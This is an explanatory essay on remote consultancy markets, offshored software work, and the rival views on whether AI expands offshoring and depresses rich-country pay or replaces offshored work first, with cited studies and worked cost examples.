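# Remote consultancy markets, offshored technical work and wage pressure from AI

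## How skilled technical work is sold across borders and how the saving is calculated

Offshoring is having work done in another country, by a firm's own staff or by an outside supplier. Outsourcing is buying work from an outside supplier, in the same country or abroad. A London bank that pays a consultancy in Leeds to run its database is only outsourcing, while one that opens its own engineering office in Bengaluru is only offshoring, though people often use the words interchangeably. Programming, engineering design and data analysis are well suited to both because the product is a file, which costs almost nothing to send. A remote consultancy market is any market in which buyers purchase such work at a distance, from a $100 website repair to a ten-year contract with a large IT company.

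Most buyers purchase technical work from abroad because it costs less. Pay for similar work differs several-fold between countries, and profiting from that difference is called price arbitrage. An onshore worker is based in the buyer's own country, while an offshore worker does work for that buyer from a lower-wage country.

Language models that write code might make a programmer in Lahore more useful to a client in Chicago, which would expand offshoring and lower pay in rich countries. They might instead do the offshored work themselves. Or pay gaps might persist and demand for software might grow, so that neither effect is large. Which outcome is most plausible depends a good deal on how buyers purchase the work and its total cost to them.

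### The four routes

Online labour platforms, websites where clients hire and pay freelancers, are the best documented of the routes because they record the activity on them. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) describes how hiring works on one of them, Freelancer.com. A client posts a job with the skills required and a range of acceptable bids. Freelancers respond with a short written proposal and a bid, which for a fixed-price job is the sum the client will owe on completion. The site's algorithm ranks applicants mostly by reputation and past performance, without using the bid or the proposal. The client then picks someone or no one, and the winner has 46 hours to accept. Workers therefore propose their own price, but within the client's range and in competition with many others. Coding jobs in the paper's sample drew an average of 29 applications before the release of ChatGPT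 in November 2022 and 63 afterwards. The jobs are small, with the average completed job in the company's 2024 financial year paying $334.

Clients bear most of the risk of bad work on a platform. They can limit the loss by splitting a job into stages and paying for each separately, but Freelancer.com requires only that the work be "satisfactory" and charges a fee for settling disputes. Freelancers risk having no work. In Kenya, according to *Decent Work Standards and Non-Conventional Work* (2026), foreign clients can pay better than the local alternatives, but work arrives irregularly, and freelancers spend unpaid hours searching for jobs and building a reputation. *Gender and Digital Platform Work During Turbulent Times* (2026) notes that platform workers usually count as self-employed in their home countries, so they go without minimum wages, overtime, health insurance and paid leave.

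The platform charges both the freelancer and the client. Upwork, a much larger American competitor of Freelancer.com, has since May 2025 charged freelancers between 0% and 15% of their earnings on each new contract, depending on supply and demand for that type of work, according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). Clients pay a further 5%, or 10% on a plan aimed at larger customers, with two percentage points off for eligible clients who pay by bank transfer. Upwork also sells the virtual tokens that freelancers need to bid. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) explains that a paid membership on Freelancer.com buys a larger monthly allowance of bids. Both sites therefore earn money from people who never win a job. Customers spent $4.0 billion through Upwork in 2025, and the company's revenue was $788 million, about a fifth of that. This slightly overstates Upwork's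 share because the company acts as the supplier on some projects and counts the entire contract as revenue.

An IT services firm, such as Tata Consultancy Services or Infosys in India, sells a team or a finished result. The firm negotiates the price with the buyer, and its salaried programmers have no part in it. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm promises a working system for a set sum, so overruns and repairs come out of its own profit. Under a "time and materials" contract, it bills by the hour, and the buyer carries most of that risk. The firm keeps the margin between what it bills and what its staff cost, which the buyer usually cannot see. Upwork runs a small business of this kind through a subsidiary, Lifted. For what it calls Managed Services, Lifted engages the workers, invoices the client and, according to the filing, "assumes responsibility for the work performed". American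 accounting rules treat Upwork as the seller in those deals, so it counts the whole contract value as revenue.

A captive centre is a company's own offshore office, usually called a global capability centre in India. The company hires engineers onto its own payroll at local market wages, bears all the risk of bad work, and keeps the margin that a supplier would have taken. It also has to rent offices, find managers and keep the engineers supplied with work, so captive centres suit firms that need hundreds of engineers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026), a study of 5,414 multinationals with headquarters in the Americas and Europe, describes India as these firms' primary offshore engineering hub. NCAER (2025), an Indian economic research institute, cites a forecast by the industry body Nasscom and the consultancy KPMG of about 1,900 such centres in India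 by 2025, a market of some $60 billion.

A company can also hire one person abroad directly. If it has no legal presence in Manila, it cannot easily put someone there on its payroll, so it pays an intermediary called an "employer of record" to do so. The intermediary formally employs the worker, runs the payroll, pays the taxes and statutory benefits, and bills the client. The client agrees on a salary with the worker, directs the work, and bears the risk if it is poor. The intermediary is responsible for complying with employment law and charges a monthly fee per worker or a percentage of pay. Upwork also sells this service. Its enterprise clients pay a subscription plus a service fee that rises with their spending on workers.

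### Who buys, who sells and what the work pays

Galdin and Silbert give country shares for Freelancer.com in 2019, counting jobs posted in English with bids in US dollars. Employers in the United States posted 25.5% of them, in Australia 11%, in the United Kingdom 9.5% and in Canada 5%, so four rich English-speaking countries account for half. On the other side of the market 28% of freelancers were in India, 7% in Pakistan, 5% in the Philippines, 4% in Indonesia and 3% in Bangladesh. India also posted 8.5% of the jobs, so buying and selling do not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. (The restriction to English and dollars presumably tilts the picture towards American buyers, and the shares count jobs and people, not money.)

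The market for coding work looks much the same. American clients posted a third of the jobs in Galdin and Silbert's main sample, which covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 posted between January 2021 and July 2024. India's share of workers was 36% before ChatGPT and 30% after. The pattern also holds in the data that Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues (2022) collected from a large job platform for *The International Price of Remote Work*. There, 88% of employers were in member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and 70% of workers were outside it.

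Sellers' earnings at home are hard to establish because few statistical offices in the selling countries publish a figure specifically for software developers, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does for the buying side. For India, the closest substitute is *Software developers*, from the pay-survey organisation WageIndicator, which gives a pay range covering most people in the job. The Philippine government runs a wage survey, but the 2024 results in BusinessWorld's *PHL monthly full-time wage averages P21,544* (2025) are for the whole information and communications industry. PhilSTAR Life lists the best-paid occupations from the same survey, including programmers in insurance and pension funding, but their pay is surely above the norm for programmers.

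| Country and group | Pay in local currency | US dollars a year, approximate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, software developers, median, May 2025 | $135,980 a year | 136,000 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| India, software developers, range for the majority, 2026 | ₹44,792 to ₹311,759 a month | 6,300 to 43,700 | WageIndicator |
| Philippines, all full-time staff in information and communications, average, 2024 | ₱43,676 a month | 9,200 | BusinessWorld |
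| Philippines, applications programmers in insurance and pension funding, average, 2024 | ₱96,360 a month | 20,300 | PhilSTAR Life |

The conversions use 85.58 rupees and about 57 pesos to the dollar. The median American developer earns three times the top of the Indian range and more than twenty times the bottom. Seniority explains some of the gap, since the Indian range runs from beginners to veterans. But after controlling for differences between workers, Brinatti and colleagues still found that Indian freelancers earned about a third of American pay. That gap tracks income per head in the worker's country.

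Exchange rates do a lot of the work here. Across all jobs, figures from the OECD put average pay at $70,627 a year in the United States and, at market exchange rates, $2,959 in India, a ratio of 24 to 1. Allowing for India's lower prices raises the Indian figure to $12,478 and brings the ratio under 6 to 1. The American buyer pays at the market rate while the Indian worker shops at Indian prices, so a wage that looks tiny in Chicago can be a good one in Pune. The average salaried worker in India earned close to ₹23,000 a month in 2025, according to Data For India's *Salaried jobs in India*, which means that even the bottom of the developers' range is nearly twice the national average. (It has not been a golden decade for them all the same: the same analysis has Indian software developers' pay falling between 2012 and 2024 once inflation is taken out.)

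The *Introduction to the book* (2026) that opens the collection *Digital Labour in a Turbulent Era* argues that platforms and outsourcing firms move to poorer countries largely to keep labour costs down, and that short contracts and weak social protection push part of the workers' living costs onto their families and communities. If that is right, some of the buyer's saving comes from costs that those families and communities bear.

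### Delivered cost

A buyer who compares $136,000 with $20,000 and expects to save 85% will be disappointed. What matters to the buyer is delivered cost, meaning what an hour's worth of finished work costs once fees, coordination and differences in productivity are counted:

c = (w(1 + f) + k) / q

Here w is the offshore worker's hourly pay, and f is any intermediary's fees and margin as a fraction of that pay. The coordination cost per hour, k, is what the buyer spends on specifying, supervising, checking and correcting remote work, beyond what the same work would need at home. Productivity relative to an onshore worker is q, so q = 0.7 means the offshore worker finishes 70% as much in an hour.

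In an invented example, an onshore programmer costs $80 an hour. An offshore programmer earns $25 an hour and does 0.7 times as much work in that hour (q = 0.7). The intermediary adds 30% to the pay, and coordination costs $15 an hour, bringing the total to $47.50. An hour's worth of onshore work takes the offshore programmer 1/0.7, or about 1.43, hours, so the delivered cost is $47.50 / 0.7, about $68. The buyer saves 15%, although the offshore programmer's pay is 69% lower. Of the $55 gap in pay, fees account for $7.50, coordination for $15 and slower work for about $20.

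The saving is also fragile. With everything else held fixed, it disappears if q drops below about 0.59, coordination costs more than $23.50 an hour, or the offshore worker's pay rises above about $31.50. Cutting offshore pay by 10% lowers delivered cost by about 7%, since pay and the fees on it are only part of the numerator. A 10% rise in productivity lowers it by 9%, so a buyer in this position should care somewhat more about a programmer's productivity than about their pay.

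The numbers in the example are hypothetical but plausible. The American median of $135,980 is about $65 an hour over a standard working year, and payroll taxes and benefits would raise it to about $80. Upwork's fee schedule gives a range for f. In the example on Upwork's help page, a freelancer who wants to take home $20 after a 10% fee has to bill $22.22. A client paying the standard 5% fee then spends $23.33, so f is about 0.17. With the highest fees on both sides (15% and 10%) f is 0.29, and with the lowest (0% and 3%) it is 0.03. The $25 wage is, if anything, high, because the top of the Indian salary range is only about $21 an hour. At $15 an hour, with the other terms unchanged, delivered cost falls to about $49 and the saving rises to 38%. This helps explain why large firms run captive centres, where they pay local salaries.

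The routes differ in the supplier's margin and in who supervises the work. An IT services firm charges a large margin, which raises f, but its own managers do much of the supervising, which lowers k. On a platform, f is modest and the client does all the checking. A captive centre has no outside margin, but the company pays for the office and its managers, which for a small team can easily cost more than a supplier would have charged.

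The formula treats q as a known number, but a client hiring a stranger does not know q until the work arrives, and sometimes the work is useless, which amounts to a q near zero. Clients seem to take this risk into account, since the lowest bidder won only 24% of the awarded coding jobs in Galdin and Silbert's data before ChatGPT and 16% afterwards. Part of that drop is probably arithmetic, because a client with twice as many bids is less likely to pick the lowest. The formula also assumes that k applies to the extra hours. If coordination instead costs $15 per hour's worth of finished work, however long the work takes, the delivered cost in the example is about $61 and the saving 23%.

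### From a cheaper alternative to wage pressure

Wage pressure occurs when a cheaper alternative for buyers keeps pay, hours or hiring below what they would otherwise have been. It can occur even if no work moves abroad. Suppose the $80 programmer wants $85. An employer who can only hire locally weighs the raise against the trouble of finding someone else in town. An employer who could get the same work from abroad for $68 can refuse more easily, and a programmer who knows this may never ask.

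The cost of moving work abroad limits this fallback. Someone has to write down what the current programmer knows, and the employer may have to pay severance. In the example, the employer gains $12 on each hour's worth of work moved. If the move costs more than that, spread over the life of the arrangement, a well-informed programmer can ignore the threat. The pressure on the onshore wage therefore depends on the $68 plus the cost of moving, much more than on the $25 that the offshore worker earns.

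How much work moves offshore to save money depends on how easily one worker can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the relative hours of two groups of workers when their relative cost changes by 1%. The higher it is, the more work a given difference in delivered cost shifts. It is presumably high for well-specified testing and routine web programming. Offshoring can hold down pay for some onshore workers and raise it for others, even in the same office. For example, a designer who decides what the software should do becomes more valuable when programming gets cheaper, because more projects are worth starting.

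Pressure can also show in hiring or hours well before it shows in pay. Cutting the wages of existing staff causes resentment and drives out the people who can most easily leave, while leaving a vacancy unfilled upsets no one inside the firm. Freelancers can feel the pressure as fewer jobs or fewer hours at the same posted rate. The best evidence that employers adjust in this order comes from a different shock, the arrival of the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting it cut firms' quarterly technical hiring by 29% after a year, with no effect on separations (people leaving or losing their jobs) or total technical headcount. Data on layoffs or staff numbers alone would not have shown the change. Offshoring may not work the same way, but employers have the same reasons to leave current staff alone.

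Average pay can even rise while this goes on. For example, a team of eight senior programmers on $90 an hour and four juniors on $50 has an average of about $77. If two juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises 7% to $82, although nobody has had a raise. This could happen in practice, because the fall in hiring that Raymond and Dillon found was concentrated among juniors in the roles with the most coding.

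### Measuring the pressure

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened otherwise, so they usually estimate the effect with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change over time in an affected group and subtract the change in a less affected one. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel had nothing happened.

The Copilot study shows why the subtraction is needed. Between January 2022 and December 2024, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% at firms that never adopted the tool, so a before-and-after comparison of adopters would have mixed Copilot's effect with a general decline in hiring. Raymond and Dillon also couldn't simply compare adopters with other firms, because early adopters had already been hiring more. They relied instead on the timing of contract reviews. All the firms were already GitHub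 customers, their contracts came up for review on schedules fixed before Copilot existed, and a review was a convenient time to buy it. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower, equivalent to a fall from about 55 people a quarter to 51. Only a minority of reviewed firms had adopted Copilot because of the review, so the effect on those firms must be larger, with an estimated fall from 55 to 39. As a check, Raymond and Dillon confirmed that reviews made no difference to technical hiring before Copilot went on sale, or to the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals afterwards.

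Many other studies have no record of who uses AI and rely on AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. Researchers typically break an occupation into tasks, rate each task and combine the ratings. They then compare highly exposed occupations with less exposed ones, often in a difference-in-differences design. A high score does not mean that jobs are disappearing. Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *India's Jobs in Transition*, applied two widely used indices to Indian occupations and found software and database professionals among the most exposed, yet software, database and network professionals gained about 2.4 million wage jobs between 2018 and 2025. (Much of that period came before language models were any good at programming, so the growth is weak comfort about what comes next.)

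Exposure scores have two weaknesses that matter for offshoring. First, exposed occupations can shrink for reasons unrelated to AI. Raymond and Dillon estimate that such occupation-wide slumps account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Second, the task lists behind many scores describe American jobs, and Ahmed and colleagues criticize the lack of a comparable survey for India. A developer in Hyderabad who spends the day on maintenance and testing can therefore get the same score as one in Seattle who spends it in design meetings.

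## The view that AI widens offshoring and lowers pay in high-wage countries

Richard Baldwin, a trade economist now at the Swiss business school IMD, made this case before language models could write usable code. His book *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019) argued that machine translation and better tools for remote work would let foreign professionals compete for office jobs in rich countries without leaving home. He calls this telemigration, which he defines in *AI, Globalisation and the Future of Work* (2022) as "people sitting in one nation & working in offices in another". In an interview republished from Quartz by the World Economic Forum (2019), he complained that people talked about robots every day but missed that the same technology was transforming globalisation. He was blunter in November 2021, saying that people who can work from home should "be scared" because somebody in India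 or elsewhere will do the job for much less (quoted in Thier, 2023, *Remote work could be why you lose your job*).

Baldwin still makes this prediction, but with much less alarm. According to the business-research firm IMA India, in 2026 he expected a boom in services offshoring and narrower income gaps between countries, with no lasting net loss of jobs. He reasons that language models spread skill, because developers train them on the work of highly paid professionals in rich countries and anyone can then use them for a modest monthly subscription. If a task still needs a human, a firm may do better to employ that person where pay is low. The condition that the task still needs a human is fairly new. Baldwin (2024), in *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation*, asserted without any such condition that generative AI "doesn't automate work".

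Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist who co-wrote a 2013 study rating 47% of American jobs as automatable, makes a similar argument. Frey (2025) writes of "virtual migrants" who reach customers in rich countries from home. In remarks to *Die Zeit*, reported in osna.fm's *AI Drives Job Outflow to Low‑Wage Nations, Oxford Economist Frey Warns*, he says that a software developer in Manila earns far less than one in Frankfurt, and that AI makes less qualified people productive enough to offer their work from anywhere. The jobs Europe loses this way would not be lost to automation, "but for the German worker it feels the same".

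### How AI could make offshore work cheaper to buy

Baldwin has stressed language longer than any other barrier. Baldwin (2024) predicted that simultaneous speech translation would bring English speakers "much tougher competition". IMA India reports that he now sees the long-standing English advantage of India and the Philippines weakening, as translation opens the market to skilled workers in Latin America, Southeast Asia, Africa and China. Indian programmers therefore have some of the same reasons to worry as American ones.

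There is some evidence that language models already help non-native English speakers compete for remote work. *Levelling the playing field* (Wong, 2025) describes a working paper by Jingman Cao and Zhonglin Li that compares native and non-native English speakers on Upwork in the 11 months before and after ChatGPT's release. In a shrinking market, non-native speakers' total earnings improved by 5.5% relative to native speakers', and they formed more connections with clients in rich countries. But when Cao and Li reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, they still found a 3.2% improvement, so more than half of the gain may come from a trend that began before ChatGPT.

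AI can also explain unfamiliar code. A programmer in Lahore who gets stuck on an undocumented function at ten in the morning may wait a day for an answer from a colleague in Chicago, where it is close to midnight. Raymond and Dillon describe how programmers can use GitHub Copilot's chat window to ask in ordinary language how existing code works, look up the business rules behind it and track down errors. They suggest that such tools could make offshore staff more attractive by reducing the difficulty of working across time zones and helping remote developers learn a company's private systems, although their comparison by location found no shift in hiring towards India. The benefit should be greatest for people with no one nearby to ask. It is probably smaller when the specification is unclear, since an AI assistant can list the open questions but someone who knows the client's business has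 to answer them.

This view also draws on the finding that AI raises weaker workers' output most. Baldwin cites an experiment with 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, in which ChatGPT cut the time for a set of tasks by 25% and raised quality by 40%, with the largest gains among the least skilled. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) cites four studies with the same general pattern. Applying the finding to offshoring assumes that offshore workers are weaker, which is not necessarily true. If an engineer in Hyderabad gets less done because nobody has explained the project, a tool that makes up for missing skill won't help much.

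Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025) tested that step. They hired 100 American and 100 South African online professionals, all with at least a university education, and had half of each group use AI. Everyone drafted an email, devised an advertising concept and analysed sales figures. The Americans scored higher on every task, with and without AI, but the South Africans gained more from AI, which narrowed the gap. The team then paid American professionals to guess whether each of the 600 answers came from an American or a foreign worker. Their guesses were right 60% of the time for answers written without AI, and no better than chance for those written with it. The team concluded in *Harvard Business Review* that AI makes foreign and domestic remote workers more interchangeable.

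The experiment supports the view less strongly than that conclusion suggests. The judges could barely tell the two groups apart to begin with, since guessing alone would be right 50% of the time. The tasks were short and self-contained, involved no programming, and required little of the coordination that makes offshore projects expensive. Raymond and Dillon also found that junior hiring fell, which shows that larger gains for weaker workers need not lead to more hiring of them.

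### The saving when both workers use AI

In the invented example, the offshore programmer's delivered cost was about $68 against $80 onshore, a saving of 15%. Suppose that AI cuts the coordination cost k from $15 an hour to $8 and raises relative productivity q from 0.7 to 0.9, while pay and fees stay at $32.50:

c = ($32.50 + $8) / 0.9 = $45

The saving is now 44%. An employer who had little reason to bother with offshoring has a strong one.

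The onshore programmer can buy the same subscription, however. If it makes them 30% more productive, work that used to cost $80 costs $80 / 1.3, or about $62, and the saving falls to 27%. (The 0.9 still measures the offshore programmer against an onshore one without AI.)

That is still well above 15%, and the whole increase comes from cheaper coordination, an expense the buyer has only with the offshore worker. The two productivity gains roughly cancel out, because going from 0.7 to 0.9 is a gain of 29%, almost the same as the onshore programmer's 30%. If k had stayed at $15, the saving would be about 14%, slightly lower than before AI. If AI made the onshore programmer 51% more productive instead of 30%, the saving would be back at 15% even with the cheaper coordination. The case therefore depends on AI helping offshore workers more than onshore ones, either by raising their productivity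 by a larger percentage or by making them easier to work with.

On the same numbers, an onshore programmer could become more productive and still lose bargaining power. Before AI, an onshore programmer had to cost about $68 an hour to match the offshore alternative. When both use AI, that falls to $45 × 1.3, or $58.50. The onshore programmer does 30% more work in an hour, but the hourly cost at which an employer would be indifferent between the two is about $9 lower, leaving aside the expense of moving the work.

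### Commoditisation and pay

More offshoring need not lower pay in rich countries, and Baldwin does not forecast that it will. In one example from the 2024 slides, AI raises the skills and incomes of high-skilled workers by 10% and those of low-skilled workers by 30%, so the gap narrows while everyone gains. The claim that pay falls needs a further argument. One such argument is commoditisation, a change that leads buyers to treat workers as interchangeable and choose more by price.

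Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, model the process with workplaces such as fast-food kitchens and warehouses in mind. A job consists of many tasks, and the firm has standardised a share s of them. The quality of the firm's technology, z, determines the results of the standardised tasks, whoever performs them. The results of the rest depend on the worker's know-how, ω. The job's output is

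A = z^s × ω^(1−s)

Unlike with automation, people still perform every task, but it matters less which people. If one worker has twice the know-how of another, the better worker produces 74% more when s is 0.2 but only 15% more when s is 0.8, so the firm has much less reason to insist on hiring the better one.

The effect on pay depends on some assumptions about hiring. Jobs are durable, so that when a worker leaves, the firm still has a position to fill. Creating jobs is costly, which stops new firms from rushing in and bidding up wages. Firms and workers need time to find each other, and they learn how well a worker suits the job only when they meet. An unfilled job is therefore worth something to the firm, and it is worth more when the firm can fill it quickly with almost anyone. Rearranging the paper's wage equation gives

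w = (Ā − v) / (1 + 1/ε)

where w is the average wage, Ā is average output per worker, v is the value of an unfilled job per period, and ε measures how strongly higher pay attracts workers. With invented values of 100 for output, 20 for v and 4 for ε, the wage is 64. Suppose standardisation raises output to 110 and v to 40. The wage falls to 56, although each worker produces more.

Fukui and colleagues prove that pay falls in this way at firms with sufficiently good technology, once they have standardised enough of the job. These firms also fill vacancies faster, so work becomes easier to find but worse paid. *Discussion of “The Commoditization of Labor”* (Kim, 2026) summarises Fukui and colleagues' main numerical exercise, in which the largest firms raise s from 0.5 to 0.63. Their output per worker rises by more than 25%, while their pay premium over small firms drops from 50% to 30%.

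Siddiq and Zhang connect the model to AI by suggesting that if AI narrows the gap between the output of strong and weak workers, clients may treat them as substitutes. In offshoring, this would make a programmer in Manila an acceptable replacement for one in Frankfurt, so the Frankfurt employer could offer lower pay.

One weakness of this application is that the model predicts no change in workers' share of output when all firms are alike and all of them standardise. Firms can easily replace workers, but workers can also easily find other jobs. In the paper's example, McDonald's can threaten to replace its staff, who can threaten to leave for Burger King. Pay then rises along with output. An AI subscription that any firm can buy looks closer to this case than to a kitchen system that only one chain owns, and Baldwin expects all firms to use generative AI just to stay competitive. Supporters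 of the view can reply that the threat to leave is weaker if the next employer can also hire in Manila. That seems right, but it requires adding a supply of foreign workers to the model.

The main result also depends on the assumption that jobs are durable. When Fukui and colleagues let unfilled jobs lose their value, the result reverses, and standardisation lowers output per worker and raises labour's share. Kim adds that replacing staff may remain costly in practice, which would weaken the effect. Because it assumes durable jobs, the model fits a permanent post on an engineering team better than a one-off website repair on Freelancer.com.

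*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes how technology can lower pay regardless of the firm's bargaining position. When technology takes over an occupation's most expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and wages tend to fall as they enter the occupation. When it takes over the simpler tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages rise. AI could therefore raise or lower programmers' pay. If it handles the difficult debugging and leaves people to follow instructions, many more people abroad could do the job. If it writes routine code and leaves people the design decisions, experienced engineers could earn more.

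### Who gains when teams span countries

The losses need not fall on everyone in the rich country. *Offshoring in a Knowledge Economy* (Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) models teams in which less skilled people do the production work and more skilled people solve the problems they can't. Suppose each programmer meets 20 problems a week, and a senior engineer spends an hour on each one the programmer can't solve. If programmers solve 60% of their problems, each leaves eight for the senior, who can support five programmers in a 40-hour week. If they solve 80%, the senior can support ten. Better workers thus let a problem-solver share knowledge with a larger team, and in the model the best workers end up with the best problem-solvers.

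The model then lets teams form between a rich North and a South where high skill is scarcer. Every Southern worker gets a better match, because Northern problem-solvers are now available. Some Northern production workers become problem-solvers for the new teams. Of those who remain in production, only the most skilled get better problem-solvers than before. The least skilled get weaker ones, because they now share the pool of problem-solvers with Southern workers. Wage inequality among non-managers rises in the South but not necessarily in the North.

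In a software company, the likely losers would be junior testers and routine programmers in Chicago, while an engineer who can direct a team in Bengaluru might gain. An AI assistant that answers the easier questions would strengthen this pattern, since each senior engineer could support more people abroad, but it could also make some of those people unnecessary. *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamas, 2025) uses a similar two-region model, with all the computing power in the rich region, to study AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In the model, basic agents reduce the rich region's net exports of problem-solving services and may even make it a net importer, while sophisticated agents increase those exports. The cross-border teams Baldwin expects are therefore only one possible result.

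### Predictions

If the view is right, the share of technical staff hired abroad should grow faster at firms that adopt AI than at similar firms that don't. The growth should extend beyond India and the Philippines. IMA India lists Nairobi, Bogotá, Quito and Cape Town among the cities where Baldwin expects skilled workers to become globally competitive.

Pay gaps between onshore and offshore workers doing the same job should narrow, especially in work that is easy to send abroad. Brinatti and colleagues reported on VoxEU that even before ChatGPT, pay on a large job platform varied less in the occupations that American employers offshored more. Rising pay abroad would slow offshoring. In the example where both sides use AI, an increase in the offshore wage from $25 to about $30 brings the saving back down to 15%. The boom Baldwin predicts therefore depends on wages adjusting more slowly than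 productivity, which he expects.

If this view is right, buyers should also choose more by price and give less weight to education, experience and ratings. Siddiq and Zhang find a small shift of this kind on Upwork. Confirming the view would require offshore hiring to hold up or grow while onshore pay came under pressure, because AI that replaced programmers everywhere could lower onshore pay too.

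## The view that AI replaces offshored work first

Baldwin's forecast of an offshoring boom covers only tasks that still need a human. The rival view is that firms have already offshored many of the tasks that don't. A manager in Chicago can hand work to a stranger in Lahore only if the manager can write down what to do, send the files and tell from the result whether the job is finished. Handing work to an AI agent requires much the same, so a firm that wants to use agents could start with its offshore contracts.

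Raymond and Dillon write cautiously that offshorable tasks "may be more easily codified" and so easier to automate. They found that adopting Copilot cut hiring of junior software engineers by about 40%, with no detectable fall for experienced ones. Junior coding jobs consist mostly of separate pieces of work that a senior colleague can specify, delegate and evaluate with little effort, while experienced engineers also design systems and have responsibilities that cross teams. An offshore team that mostly implements other people's designs resembles the junior group, so the finding gives the argument some support.

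Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) reach a similar list of features in *The Delegation Divide* by asking what agents can do. They argue that a task suits an agent if someone can state it as a goal, its inputs and outputs are digital, and someone other than the worker may accept the result. They had two language models rate 18,796 task descriptions from an American occupational database, then weighted the ratings by employment in 146 countries. Agents could do at least part of the work in tasks that fill 35.2% of working time, but could complete only 2.5% without a person doing or correcting some of it. Somebody therefore still has to pay for checking most of the work that agents can do. These totals include farming and construction, so the shares for programming are presumably much higher.

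Firms may also find it easier to cut back abroad. Raymond and Dillon cite Landier, Nair and Wulf (2009) and Bassanini, Brunello and Caroli (2017) for the idea that reputation and social pressure restrain employers less outside their headquarters country. Raymond and Dillon's own estimates are too imprecise to show whether firms cut back more abroad. A year after a contract review, technical hiring was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower at home, but the margin of error on the Indian figure runs from a fall of roughly a third to a rise of roughly a third.

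Sequoia Capital's *Services*, by Julien Bek, a partner at the venture capital firm, makes a commercial version of the argument. It advises founders of AI companies to begin with work that customers already outsource, because those customers have accepted that outsiders can do it, have a budget for it and are used to buying a result. Replacing a supplier is "a vendor swap", Bek writes, while "replacing headcount is a reorg". Sequoia profits if founders succeed at this. One of its companies, Sierra, charges $5 for each customer-support request it resolves, compared with $20 for a human agent, according to TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026). However, Bek's argument is about outsourcing rather than offshoring, so it applies equally to domestic suppliers. By the same reasoning, captive centres have some protection because their engineers are on the company's own payroll.

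### Forecasts and their dates

The deadlines for some of the boldest forecasts have already passed. In July 2023 Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, predicted that AI would eliminate outsourced coding jobs in India "up to level three" within two years, according to Fox Business' *AI will replace outsourced coders in India in 2 years*. He said that in France, by contrast, "you'll never fire a developer", which he attributed to stronger worker protection. A year after his deadline, The Economist's *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026) still put the number of Indians working in IT at around six million, although it agreed that AI is well placed to take over their tasks.

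K Krithivasan, chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services, said there might be "minimal" need for call centres in as soon as a year (*AI could kill call centres, says boss of Tata IT business*, Financial Times, 2024). But call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million, according to industry figures in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026). Krithivasan has since said that AI will not disrupt the $300 billion outsourcing industry, according to Storyboard18. His earlier forecast is more interesting, although it was wrong, because one would expect the head of an outsourcing company to make the later claim.

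Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in OpenAI, gave a later date. In February 2026 he said that IT services and business process outsourcing (back-office work such as payroll and customer support) could "almost completely disappear" within five years, according to Business Today's *Vinod Khosla warns AI could completely wipe out India’s IT outsourcing industry* (2026). Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, gave no date but told Myers and Mozur that "if a tool exists that does a job cheaper, it will be adopted" and that it was surprising this hadn't happened faster.

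Institutions with less money at stake in AI expect smaller declines. HSBC forecast in October 2025 that AI could shrink Indian IT services revenue by 8–10% over three to four years, according to johanosteyn in *Algorithm arbitrage is coming for India's outsourcing industry*. That is only 2–3% a year, which ordinary growth could easily hide. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), by the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog with Boston Consulting Group and Nasscom, projects that technology services jobs will fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031 if India does nothing, or rise to 10 million if it acts. The roadmap argues for a national training programme, so the three organisations have a reason to make inaction look harmful. Checking the projection in 2031 will require the same broad count of jobs, because The Economist's narrower count is already about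 six million.

In November 2026, Nasscom said that AI could shrink the traditional markets for software maintenance, infrastructure services and call centres, according to Times of Oman's *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets* (2026). The warning deserves some weight because Nasscom represents the companies that stand to lose. India's software exports have not collapsed so far. They grew 8.2% in the 2025/26 financial year, though business process outsourcing hardly grew, according to Huxiu's *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026).

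Rogelberg describes a test proposed by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. If AI were displacing office work at scale, the effect should show first in the Philippines and India, yet unemployment in both has fallen since 2021. This test is nearly useless for India because IT employs about 1% of the workforce. Even if half of those workers lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise by only about half a percentage point. The Philippine call-centre count is better evidence against the view, at least up to 2025.

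### When trying an agent first pays

In the invented example, an offshore programmer with AI delivers an hour's worth of work for $45, and an onshore programmer with AI delivers it for about $62. Suppose the buyer can also give the task to an agent. One attempt costs $25, of which $5 pays for the agent and $20 pays an onshore programmer on $80 an hour to spend 15 minutes checking the result. If the attempt fails, the offshore programmer does the task for the usual $45. With p as the chance that the attempt succeeds, trying the agent first costs on average

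$25 + (1 − p) × $45

Hiring the offshore programmer directly costs $45. Trying the agent first is therefore worthwhile only if $25 is less than p × $45, where p is the agent's success rate, so p must exceed 25/45, or 56%. At a success rate of 80%, the average cost is $34, a saving of about a quarter. At 40%, it is $52, which is $7 more than hiring the programmer directly.

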